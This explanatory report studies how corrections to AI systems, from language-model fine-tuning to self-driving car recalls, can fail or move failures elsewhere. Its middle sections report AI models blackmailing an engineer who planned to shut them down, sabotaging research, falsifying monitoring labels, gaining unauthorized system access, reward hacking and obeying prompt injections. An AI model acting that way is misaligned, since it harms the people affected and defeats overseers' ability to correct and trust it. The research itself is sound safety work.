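Liu and colleagues scored the model's text by its similarity to the desired text. On rephrased questions in one benchmark, ManiEdit scored 75.8 with Llama-3-8B, while GRACE and two other side-memory methods scored about 70. GRACE often fails to recognize rephrased questions, so an unedited model might well score about 70 too, just by writing fluently on the right topic. In another benchmark, ManiEdit's score fell from 78.5 on the original questions to 53.9 on rephrased ones.

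### From facts to an agent's decisions

These results carry over only partly to an agent. ROME takes its key from the last token of a named subject, but a decision such as when to let go of a cube depends on a history of observations, with no single word to attach a key to. More complicated material is harder to edit in language models too. Ren and colleagues found that most weight-editing methods did poorly on events involving several people and details, even with a single edit. A habit such as skipping safety checks resembles a single fact even less, and developers more often change it by fine-tuning.

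Many agents also reason in words before they act. In Ren and colleagues' case studies, an edited model could produce the right next word and then return to the old fact as it continued reasoning. If an agent bases its plan on the old fact, correcting its immediate answer may not change what the agent does.

Damage that looks small on a question-and-answer test can also matter more over a long task. Suppose an edit spoils 1% of previously correct decisions at random. The score on a benchmark of separate questions would fall by about one point, but an agent that needs 50 correct decisions in a row would succeed only $0.99^{50} \approx 61\%$ of the time. That rate would be higher if the agent can recover from mistakes, and could be lower if it drifts into unfamiliar states.

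Direct edits to robot policies are more relevant evidence. Abbas and Seraj's four edits to a robot arm's policy, described earlier, used a formula closely related to MEMIT's. All four did well on the recorded decisions, effectively a reliability test, but only one made the arm succeed in most complete runs. Reliability on recorded decisions evidently predicts very little about whether a policy will succeed in complete runs.

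The gate on one of those edits, much like a stored key in GRACE, limits when the correction applies. Coelho and Solowjow's hammer edit had a similar trigger, but some runs that had succeeded before the edit failed after it. Even a perfectly timed correction changes where a robot's arm goes next, whereas a language model correction that triggers only on the right question can leave every other answer unchanged.

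These robot experiments tested one repair at a time, and the language models in this section have at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current ones. Neither set of experiments shows how a robot policy would perform after 100 successive edits, but the results from the code models are good reason to worry. Developers who expect to make many corrections could keep the original weights and, as MEMIT allows, recalculate all the corrections as one batch whenever they add more, instead of applying each edit on top of the last. They would then have to repeat the tests on complete tasks, including those that earlier edits had fixed.

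## Does training away one bad behaviour carry over to new situations?

Developers usually use narrow fine-tuning, rather than a weight edit, to correct a habit such as deceiving users. The training examples cover only some of the situations the model will encounter, and what it learns from them can be too narrow or too broad.

### Safe in conversation, unsafe with tools

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, some models blackmailed an engineer after reading company emails that showed he was about to shut them down and was having an affair.

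*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this behaviour in the Claude 4 models mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools for things like sending emails or running programs. This had been enough when people mostly chatted with models. In *agentic* tasks, where a model acts by itself with tools, Claude seems to have fallen back on what it learned before safety training, including stories about machines that turn on people. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

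Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether later training had encouraged the blackmail. They think it did not, because misbehaviour kept falling during further reinforcement learning. But that experiment used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it is weak evidence about the effects of training on coding or other skills.

### Training on cases like the test

The obvious patch was to train on similar dilemmas. The researchers had Claude generate and answer thousands of them, kept the answers in which it didn't misbehave, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on those. For a second dataset, they told Claude to think carefully about ethics when answering, then removed that instruction before training. Claude behaved well in both datasets, but gave better reasons in the second.

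In a third dataset, the user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer. The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over three test dilemmas: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
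| Similar dilemmas, right action with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of the right action barely helped. Adding the reasons for the action helped much more, and the difference remained when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 conversations. This is good evidence that the reasoning mattered, though it comes from one model and one family of tests.

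The last two rows look equally good, but their results differed in a separate automated audit that checks for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, even with 85 million tokens of well-reasoned answers. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Kutasov and colleagues call training on similar dilemmas risky because it removes the failure from the one test that used to reveal it and leaves the wider problem largely in place.

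Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the artificial dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is stronger evidence.

The advice data's effect also depended on the last step in making it, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. So unfamiliar situations did little unless the answers were also good, and training on good answers to dilemmas like those in the test did not carry over to the audit. The advice data also drew on many parts of the constitution,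 while the dilemmas all had much the same structure. Its wider effect may therefore come from covering more topics rather than from being unlike the test, and the experiments don't separate these explanations.

### Documents and stories

The same researchers tried changing how the model predicts AI systems in general will behave. Before fine-tuning it on conversations, they trained it on artificial documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was written about blackmail. With a large, carefully made collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

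Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories described characters who set boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether that mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked. They are more confident that documents taught the constitution's content better than question-and-answer conversations with the same information.

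Models trained on the documents kept their advantage over one that wasn't during further reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. But Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning *reward hacking* if its training tasks encouraged it. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on documents before fine-tuning can also change what it learns from the fine-tuning. They trained models on documents with different descriptions of how an AI should behave, then fine-tuned them on identical examples of good behaviour. The models could still end up with different values. The examples evidently fit more than one set of values, and the earlier documents influenced which one a model learned. A developer who has tested a set of corrective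 examples on one model therefore can't assume that it will have the same effect on another.

Newer models still behave badly in agentic work. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers. That summer, Claude models also gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this access to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already reported both problems in earlier models, and training had not removed them. The models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards, which might have prevented the access in ordinary use.

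The experiments with advice and documents show that broad improvement is possible, but they don't show that it is typical. Lindsey (2026), from the same company, is less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### When narrow training spreads too far

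Fine-tuning can also change much more than developers intend. Betley and colleagues, among others, found in 2025 that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that training data that looks harmless can have the same effect. In one earlier study, the data consisted of biographical facts, each harmless on its own.

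These experiments show that training on a narrow dataset can have broad effects. Most of them used bad examples, however, so they don't show that a well-meant correction will spread in the same way. The advice dataset, at 3 million tokens, also had a broad effect, but a desirable one.

Perhaps both problems have the same cause. A few thousand examples of a model refusing to blackmail someone fit the rule "don't blackmail people in company emails" as well as the rule "don't harm people to get your way". Examples of insecure code fit both "write code like this" and "be careless with users". The examples alone don't determine which rule the model learns. This account fits Li and colleagues' result, but developers can't use it to predict how far the effects of training on a particular dataset will spread, so they still have to measure them.

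### The Whac-A-Mole effect

Image classifiers are a simpler setting, where researchers can work out exactly how a fix spreads. A network that learns to recognize waterbirds may rely on the water in the background, because most of its training pictures of waterbirds show water. Developers can patch this by randomly swapping the backgrounds in the training pictures, so that the background no longer predicts the answer. In 2023, Z. Li, Evtimov and colleagues showed that when pictures contain several misleading cues, such a fix can reduce a network's reliance on one cue but increase its reliance on another, a problem they called the "Whac-A-Mole dilemma".

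Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains when this happens. In the simplified model, the true feature (here the bird) and each cue cast a weighted vote. If a feature points to the right answer in a share $\rho$ of the training pictures, its weight is

$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The classifier is right if the total is positive:

$$M = s_{\text{bird}} + \sum_{\text{helpful cues}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading cues}} s_j$$

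Randomizing a cue in training removes it from the sums and leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged.

Suppose the bird has a weight of 2, the background 3 and a photographer's watermark 1.5. They would then indicate the right answer in about 88%, 95% and 82% of training pictures, respectively. The table gives $M$ for pictures in which the bird reliably indicates the right answer.

| Picture | No fix | Watermark randomized | Background randomized |
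|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues helpful | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Only background misleading | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Only watermark misleading | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Both cues misleading | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Before any fix, the classifier fails only when the background and the watermark are both misleading. Randomizing the watermark doesn't fix that case, and it makes the classifier fail when only the background is misleading. The classifier gives the background no more weight than before, but it can no longer use the watermark to outweigh it.

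In general, randomizing a helpful cue $j$ turns a right answer into a wrong one exactly when

$$0 < M \le s_j$$

where $M$ is the total before the fix. The worst total in the table still rises with every cue that the developers randomize, so accuracy on the worst kind of picture never falls. That is less reassuring than it sounds. Randomizing the watermark leaves the worst accuracy at zero and raises the number of failing kinds of picture from one to two. If pictures with a misleading background and a helpful watermark are common in use, the classifier is worse off overall.

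Randomizing the background instead lets the network classify every kind of picture correctly, even though it still uses the watermark. This works whenever the true feature outweighs the remaining cues combined, as 2 outweighs 1.5 here. Starting with the strongest cue means randomizing the fewest cues to reach that point.

### Does this hold in real networks?

Alavi tested the theory on photographs of birds with two cues, background and watermark. The ordinary network classified 98.9% of normal test pictures correctly, but only 66.5% of the kind it handled worst. Randomizing backgrounds raised this worst accuracy to 93.4%, but accuracy on pictures with only a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomizing watermarks raised the worst accuracy to 85.8%, but accuracy on pictures with only a misleading background fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. Randomizing both cues raised the worst accuracy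 to 98.2%. The partial fixes were still worth having here, because they raised the worst accuracy by 19 to 27 points and lowered accuracy elsewhere by four to six.

The loss was much larger when the true feature was weak. In a second experiment, a network had to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four artificial cues, such as a coloured border. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average when the developers randomized a cue that had been helping while a misleading one remained uncorrected. The theory predicted the direction of 97.6% of the statistically significant changes in accuracy. Contrary to the theory, however, further randomization lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on pictures whose misleading cues had all been randomized. In many of these pictures the animal was hard to recognize, and the network had been relying on the remaining cues to answer correctly.

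Alavi then doubled the number of cues to eight and randomized four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points when only the other four were misleading, and no combination of those four showed a significant improvement in accuracy. Learning to ignore four cues had not taught the network to ignore cues in general.

Bad corrections can do more damage than missing ones. In the bird experiment, Alavi randomized the background and, in 5% of the training pictures, pasted in the wrong bird without changing the label. Worst-case accuracy dropped from 93.4% to 63.4%. These errors make the bird a less reliable predictor of the label, so the network relies on the watermark instead. The theory originally gave a tolerable error rate of 10%. After the experiment contradicted this, Alavi adjusted the formula to account for one class making up only 21% of the data, which lowered the rate to 3%. This fits the result but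 still needs to be tested on new data.

Automatic editing tools also make the opposite mistake of leaving the cue in place. Alavi's system used a network's errors to guess which cues the network relied on. With exact edits for those cues, it reached 98.0% on the worst bird pictures, compared with 78.9% with edits from an image generator. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits in the generator tests changed the background. In these tests, the system could often identify the fault but could not produce good enough examples to train it away.

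### Covering more situations

A language model doesn't add up a few independent votes, so Alavi's formulas don't apply directly to Claude, but one of Kutasov and colleagues' remedies resembles a background swap. In the old safety training, tools were almost always absent, so a model could associate careful behaviour with plain conversations. The researchers took conversations with harmful requests and added descriptions of tools, which the model never needed, and longer, more varied developer instructions. Reinforcement learning on the altered conversations reduced misbehaviour in the agentic dilemmas faster than training on the originals alone. The effect was small but statistically significant, and because the user requests were unchanged, the variety of the surroundings is a likely cause.

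In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested variety differently, by changing how many benchmarks a fix had to improve. For each of ten failures, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, AI agents searched for ways to train that failure out of small language models. A method had to improve three to five benchmarks together, and it scored zero if it failed to improve even one. On a further benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the original model for all ten failures. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

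The hidden benchmarks varied in difficulty. For power seeking, the hidden test consisted of new games from the same collection. For *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the text it is processing, the hidden test switched to an agent with tools. The training gain carried over to the agent too, whereas Claude 4's safety training had failed to carry over to agents with tools. The models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, but the chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

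Scores on a test of following precise instructions fell after all ten of these fixes, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues had set a limit on lost capability, but with 200 questions it could miss a drop of about 11 points. None of the ten drops was statistically significant by itself. But if the training had no effect on this skill, all ten scores would fall only about one time in a thousand. The true probability is higher because the runs shared models and questions, but a real loss is still the more likely explanation. The fix for reward hacking also lowered the score on one of the two other capability tests by 10 points.

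Fixing one failure can also make another worse. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 work on all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and rejected any training data that made any failure significantly worse. After more than 50 attempts, the best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The 65% is probably a little too high, because they used the same audit to guide the search and choose the best dataset.

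## What do runtime rules and software fixes in self-driving cars show?

In a simulator, researchers can run the old and new policies on identical scenes and count what a patch fixed and what it broke, but they can't do this on public streets. The evidence there comes from recall reports, regulators' letters and crash investigations, which describe failures in detail but rarely give the number of times the cars handled the same situation correctly. These documents also cover whole driving systems, which combine learned networks with hand-written rules, and often don't identify which part failed.

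### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for such a bus in Atlanta, then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

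Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers fill in themselves. The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. According to Waymo, this feature caused the problem only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The software could then wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car would drive on to clear the path.

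An update to one component had thus caused a failure through another, existing component. This is a displaced failure in the strict sense only if Waymo changed the predictions to correct an earlier failure, which would make the change a patch that moved the failure to school buses. If the change was a general improvement, the failure arose the same way but there was no patch. Waymo's report doesn't give the reason for the change.

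Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed new software that no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. (In the US, a software update that corrects a safety defect counts as a recall, even if no car goes back to a workshop.)

Reversing the order of two priorities can create the opposite failure. A car that now stays stopped for a school bus might block an ambulance behind it. Waymo's report has no figures on blocked priority vehicles before or after the update, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the update had caused this problem.

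### Incidents after the fix

The school district in Austin, Texas, had asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. The district had reported five more incidents in November, though some of those cars may not have had the update yet, because Waymo was still installing it until November 17.

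The counts from that autumn also suggest the recall may not have covered every cause. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, cites 19 incidents documented by the Austin district alone. Waymo's recall report attributes only 12 citations to the defect. At least seven of the Austin incidents therefore either drew no citation or drew one that Waymo did not attribute to the defect.

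On 12 January 2026, one of the cars passed an Austin school bus in a different way. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers has some basis, but it doesn't show whether the patch worked.

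Here the software did stop the car, and a remote agent's wrong answer set it moving again. The November update might have displaced the failure. If it made cars wait longer at buses and send more questions to remote agents, it shifted part of the decision to people who see the scene only through a screen. But the cars may have sent such questions just as often before the update, and the NTSB's account doesn't cover that.

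### Did the school bus fix fail?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes the regulator's filing. Reuters reported the same in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and added that NHTSA still had to determine what caused the later incidents.

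That most incidents came after the fix sounds damning, but the period after it was also much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete. Between then and the recall query there were roughly 35 school weeks. Suppose the cars illegally passed two buses a week before the fix and 0.6 a week afterwards:

$$9 \times 2 = 18 \qquad\qquad 35 \times 0.6 = 21$$

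Most of the incidents would then have come after a fix that cut their weekly rate by 70%. The fleet was also growing, with 3,067 cars covered by the December recall and 3,871 by a recall of the same generation the following June. People were also looking harder for incidents. NHTSA's investigation began with one media report, but by winter the agency was in contact with a school district that was documenting incidents.

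The natural measure is the number of illegal passes per stopped bus encountered. NHTSA requested the number of encounters for each car in *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, a letter dated 3 December 2025. With those figures and the incident dates, the agency could work out whether the update had helped.

The same letter defines the failure much more broadly than Waymo's recall report does. NHTSA includes any case where a car passes a school bus while the stop arm is out, whatever the cause. The recall report covers only cases where the car drives on because the software wrongly classifies it as blocking a priority vehicle. Cars were still passing stopped buses after the update, so the failure clearly persisted under NHTSA's definition. The defect Waymo described may be gone, though, and the later incidents may have had other causes, such as wrong answers by remote agents. A parent would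 reasonably prefer NHTSA's definition, but an engineer needs to know what caused the later incidents to decide what to repair next.

Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This could mean that a later change solved the problem, but the evidence is limited because few school buses run in summer and illegal passes don't always lead to citations. For example, the first incident that Waymo traced to the defect did not result in a citation.

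### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble on freeways is a better example of repeated patching, because each round of failures led to a new restriction or update. The first two rows of the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed for the June recall. The other rows come from *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which both describe Waymo's November filing.

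| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix and entered planned construction zones | Freeway driving restricted until Waymo had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes under construction near San Francisco | Freeway driving restricted again; recall; new software from 16 June |
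| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction | Freeway driving stopped nationwide; second recall |

The measures after April focused on freeway closures and, according to Waymo, included better awareness of where closures are. They may have worked well for closures the company knew about. In May, though, the cars entered a closed lane by another route, between the cones that separated it from the next lane. Waymo said the software might have failed to recognize the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

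The second reason closely resembles the cause of the school bus failure. The car had to choose between two sensible goals, avoiding a hazard ahead and staying out of a construction zone, and the software ranked them wrongly. The June update changed the ranking, improved recognition of construction zones, made cars slow down when they might be in one, and changed how they respond to emergency vehicles there. Because the ranking changed, a thorough check would test whether cars that now avoid the cones come too close to other freeway hazards.

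Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. The November recall, of 4,488 vehicles, concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. This is at least partly the failure that the June recall was meant to fix. The June report defines the defect as entering freeway construction zones and driving there at speed, and on 9 November three cars entered lanes closed for construction. California's Department of Motor Vehicles also cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones when it banned Waymo from the state's freeways. The other eight incidents are harder to classify, since a lane can also be closed because of a crash or a police operation.

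This is best described as a persistent failure, but the June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall also covers the sixth. The published accounts do not give the generation of the three cars in November. If they were sixth-generation, the failure may have carried over into the new system without the June remedy ever failing on the old one.

The incidents also clustered, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May, and three on one day in November. Clustering is expected in a fleet of cars running nearly the same software, since a closure that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next. The thirteen incidents in April and May may therefore have come from only a few confusing road layouts. A summer with few or no incidents would have been poor evidence that the June update worked, because the cars may not have met another such layout.

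### Keeping the cars off the freeway

Waymo relied on restrictions while it developed a software remedy. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records that Waymo limited freeway driving after the spring incidents. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company stopped freeway driving nationwide in November, after California's ban, and was still working on the remedy when it filed the recall. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

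A restriction like this deliberately masks the failure by keeping the cars out of situations where it matters. This worked as an interim measure because a car that never enters a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane. The risk returns when the company lifts the restriction. Waymo lifted restrictions twice in 2026, and both times its cars later drove into closed lanes again.

Restrictions can also shift risk elsewhere. A trip that would have used the freeway now takes city streets, with more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, though usually at lower speeds. None of the filings compares crash rates on the two kinds of route. The city streets could easily be safer, but confirming that would require trip data.

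Waymo never accepted a comparable limit around schools. The limit the Austin district requested would have kept the cars away from most loading buses for a few hours a day while engineers looked for remaining causes. It would not have repaired the software, but it probably would have prevented the January incident, which happened at 7:55 a.m.

Waymo filed another recall on the same day in November, for intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand. In the collision that prompted it, a car followed an officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked the officer from view. The case resembles that of the drone described earlier, which dodged a tree, lost sight of it and hit it. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, so the same failure has had little time to recur.

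### A fallback that caused harm

People outside the company cannot trace most of the Waymo incidents to a particular decision in the software. Two older crashes are clearer because investigators published the sequence of events.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' suspension order. The car did this because its software was designed to move out of traffic after certain collisions and had misclassified this one as a collision with the side of the car, according to Cruise's November 2023 recall report, which covered 950 vehicles.

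Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor scrape, because a car stopped in a busy lane can cause another crash. The override's replacement action $\psi(s)$ was reasonable for the state the software had identified, but the car was in a different state, where pulling over caused harm that staying still would have avoided.

The Cruise crash isn't strictly a displaced failure, because the recall report presents the pullover fallback as part of the system's design, not as a response to earlier incidents. It would be a clear example if Cruise had added the fallback because its cars were blocking traffic after minor collisions.

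Cruise's fix made the cars stay where they were after a collision like this one. That could leave more of them stopped in traffic, but there is no useful evidence on this because Cruise had already suspended its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### One second without braking

Uber's crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the clearest case of displacement. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the company's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The NTSB's 2019 final report describes a rule that Uber called *action suppression*. Uber's developers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so they made it wait one second after it detected an emergency. During that second, the software checked the danger and looked for another path, and the safety driver could take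 over.

The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the history of her movement, which it needed to predict her path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the suppression began. The warning to the safety driver sounded only when the suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking away from the road, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor it as the probable cause of the crash.

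How much did the lost second matter? When the suppression began, the car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour, or 19.3 metres per second, with roughly 22 metres to go. With the same braking as in the earlier example of the van, it would have needed

$$\frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 23 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. Immediate full braking would thus not quite have prevented the collision, but could have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to about 10. This is a best case, because real brakes take a moment to reach full force.

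Removing the suppression alone might not have achieved even that, because of a second rule. If the hardest braking that the system allowed couldn't prevent a collision, the car was designed to sound a warning and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The suppression used up the time in which braking might have prevented a crash, and the second rule then ruled out hard braking because prevention was no longer possible.

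The perception system still produced false alarms, but the suppression kept passengers from feeling most of them. It also made the car react a second late to every real emergency that the system recognized only at the last moment. The patch would have passed a test that counted only unnecessary braking. To find this problem, Uber would have had to test the rule on real hazards that appeared late, such as a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

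After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, so it could no longer hide false alarms from passengers and had to reduce them by improving the perception system. It also began keeping the car's factory-fitted emergency braking active while its own system was driving.

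## How can developers find failures that a patch has moved?

To find a moved failure like the one caused by Uber's one-second delay, developers have to test situations that the policy handled correctly before the patch. There are too many of these to test them all, so it helps to start with quick tests that narrow the search.

### A test procedure

Developers can take these steps in order. Most of them need a simulator.

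1. *Replay the original failure.* If it happens again, the failure is persistent and the patch needs more work before any further tests. One success isn't enough, because a policy that chooses partly at random can succeed by luck.
2. *Test similar and unrelated cases.* Similar cases that the developers didn't use to make the patch show whether the correction holds only where they tested it. Unrelated cases reveal drawdown, which is mainly a risk with weight edits and fine-tuning.
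3. *Run the old and new versions on the same seeds.* A seed is a number that fixes a simulator's random events, so both versions meet the same pedestrians and weather. This step reveals individual displaced failures, including those that an average hides.
4. *Switch the patch off.* Any faulty behaviour that returns is a masked failure. If the policy learned with the patch in place, this step also measures its dependence on the patch.
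5. *Start episodes just after the patch acts.* The policy now takes over in states that full journeys may reach too rarely to reveal a displaced failure.
6. *Compare visitation distributions.* Counting how often each version reaches each state doesn't reveal failures directly, but it shows where displaced ones could occur.
7. *Log how often the patch triggers.* A patch that stays inactive when it is needed leaves a masked failure exposed. One that triggers in unexpected places can displace failures into states that nobody has tested.

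Comparing which states robots visit with and without the patch can reveal a problem long before the first crash. At junction A, the detour sends a fifth of all journeys into side street B, so 14 test journeys are enough to see a robot in B with 95% probability. Showing that the detour changed the failure rate takes thousands of journeys. Deciding what counts as the same state is difficult because no two camera images are identical, so developers have to summarize each state by a few features, such as street, speed and distance to the nearest obstacle. If they leave out lighting, they won't notice that the patched robots now meet more traffic lights in front of bright advertisements.

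### Counting in pairs

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for simulated robot arms, is a good model for the third step. It ran 14 policies twice on each of 8,000 cases. Both runs had the same starting state, seed and actions up to a certain moment. Then something changed in one run, such as the position of the target or the camera, while the other run continued undisturbed. The benchmark tests changed surroundings, not patches, but developers can use the same design with the old version in one run and the patched version in the other. If the patch is an override on a frozen policy, the two runs stay identical until the override first acts, provided that the seed also fixes the policy's own random choices.

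Each pair has one of four outcomes. The table gives the counts for MolmoAct2, the policy that did best after the changes, and for the milder junction case, assuming failures at A and in B are independent.

| | Kept success | New success | New failure | Kept failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2, 8,000 cases | 5,091 | 264 | 1,336 | 1,309 |
| Detour at junction A, 10,000 journeys | 9,656 | 184 | 144 | 16 |

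MolmoAct2 lost 13.4 points in success rate, but it failed 20.8% of the cases it had solved before. SmolVLA had the smallest average loss of all 14 policies, 11 points, yet it failed 56.1% of the cases it had solved before. It had solved only 26.1% of cases originally, so its average couldn't fall far. At the junction, the patch produced a net gain of 40 journeys, but 144 journeys that would have gone well without it went badly.

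The average failure rate can stay the same while most of the failures change. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the policy of a simulated two-legged walker on crashes that a search program had found. The walker failed on 1.6% of 1,000 random courses both before and after one such repair. But 1.4% of the courses were new failures, so the repair had fixed about 14 courses and broken about 14 others.

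Updates to language models also introduce new failures. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studies *negative flips*, which are questions that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In five updates tested on MBPP, a set of Python problems, the old models solved between 121 and 296 problems, and the new models failed between 17 and 40 of those. Sheng and Lu tested warning signs that might identify these cases in advance, such as low confidence or a large change in the model's output probabilities. No sign was best for every task and update, so developers still have to run both versions.

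### How much would have changed anyway?

The patch does not cause every new failure in a paired table. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how many failures appear without it by using a placebo, a second run of the unpatched policy on the same scene. Their patch was a small network that took control of a stalled robot arm for 40 steps and handed it back to the frozen policy. The table shows the counts implied by their published rates for a task in which the arm hits a block with a hammer.

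| Second run, compared with an unpatched first run | Kept success | New success | New failure | Kept failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the patch | 372 | 284 | 153 | 163 |
| Without the patch | 332 | 193 | 193 | 254 |

With the patch, 153 new failures appeared, but repeating the run without it produced 193. About two thirds of the apparent rescues would also have happened without the patch. The patch still raised the success rate by 13.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 17.7). On three other tasks, Sheng and colleagues detected no gain.

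They also tried a much simpler patch, a script that moves the arm back to its position 120 steps earlier. It worked about as well on the hammer task. On a task where the arm puts one object to the left of another, though, the script spoiled successful runs more often than the placebo did, by 12.6 points. The interval, from 0.8 to 24.2, barely excludes zero, but comparing a patch with a placebo can reveal this kind of displaced failure.

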